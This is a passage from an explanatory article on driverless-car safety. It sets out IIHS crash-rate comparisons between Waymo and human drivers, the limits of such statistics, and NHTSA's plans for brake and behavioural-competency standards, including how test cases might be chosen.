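Road data can still show how a fleet performs overall. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 and had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human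 drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

The difference varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Across all four cities, its cars had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, because companies must report many minor incidents that human drivers never mention. They may have misjudged some, but probably not enough to overturn the result. If they had wrongly excluded 20 Waymo crashes, Waymo's crash rate would still be 59% below the human rate. They could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

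The main drawback of the braking rule is the risk of a collision from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind these figures, reports that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of cars driven by people. Unlike Goodall's earlier figure, this is reassuring, but it covers all driving and doesn't show what happens when a robotaxi makes an emergency stop with someone close behind.

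The average can't show whether a car chooses well in an emergency either. A fleet that keeps its distance and never drives drunk could have few crashes while handling its rare emergencies badly. Deaths are also too rare to measure with this amount of data. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, even a fleet that had driven 50 million miles without a death could have a true rate of up to 6 per 100 million miles.

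The data also end in 2024, before the Santa Monica crash and the software that drove cars past school buses. Many of the problems that worry officials aren't crashes. An opinion piece in Streetsblog notes that crash statistics leave out cars that block ambulances or bike lanes or pass school buses.

### The planned federal tests

Federal safety standards don't yet cover how a self-driving car behaves. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) notes that they mainly assume a human driver. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed adapting the braking standard to cars without pedals. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the test would measure stopping distance from the moment the software sends the braking command. It would therefore test the brakes but not how long the software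 takes to detect a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in each half-second of that delay.

NHTSA has considered testing the software before. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the agency asked the public how to define and assess the safety of automated driving. But SEMA, a trade association for car accessory makers, reported that the agency still thought performance standards were premature.

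NHTSA now plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and test them. Its entry in the federal rulemaking agenda, which the Office of Management and Budget publishes, calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", along with measures to predict and track the safety results of each competency. The agency has scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026. In *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Stillman that officials want to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends.

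That would be in January 2029. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that the agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards. The agency announced the project on 30 July 2026, so if the work takes the full three years, it will have to finish the rules before it has all the data.

NHTSA hasn't said which emergencies the tests will include. The Streetsblog piece calls for manufacturers to show what their cars do when a police officer contradicts a traffic light or when the software loses confidence, and what a remote worker may authorise. The lane rule would also suit such a test, because a tester can stage an encounter with a pedestrian, first with the next lane empty and then with it occupied, and record whether the car crosses the line.

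Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. NHTSA would then have to publish the exact speeds and distances, and engineers could tune the software to those cases. Ten successful runs would also not rule out a failure rate of about one in four. The agency could instead publish a range and pick the values at random on the day of the test, as *ScenicRules* varies its scenarios. Manufacturers would find that test harder to prepare for, but they could not be certain in advance that their cars would pass.
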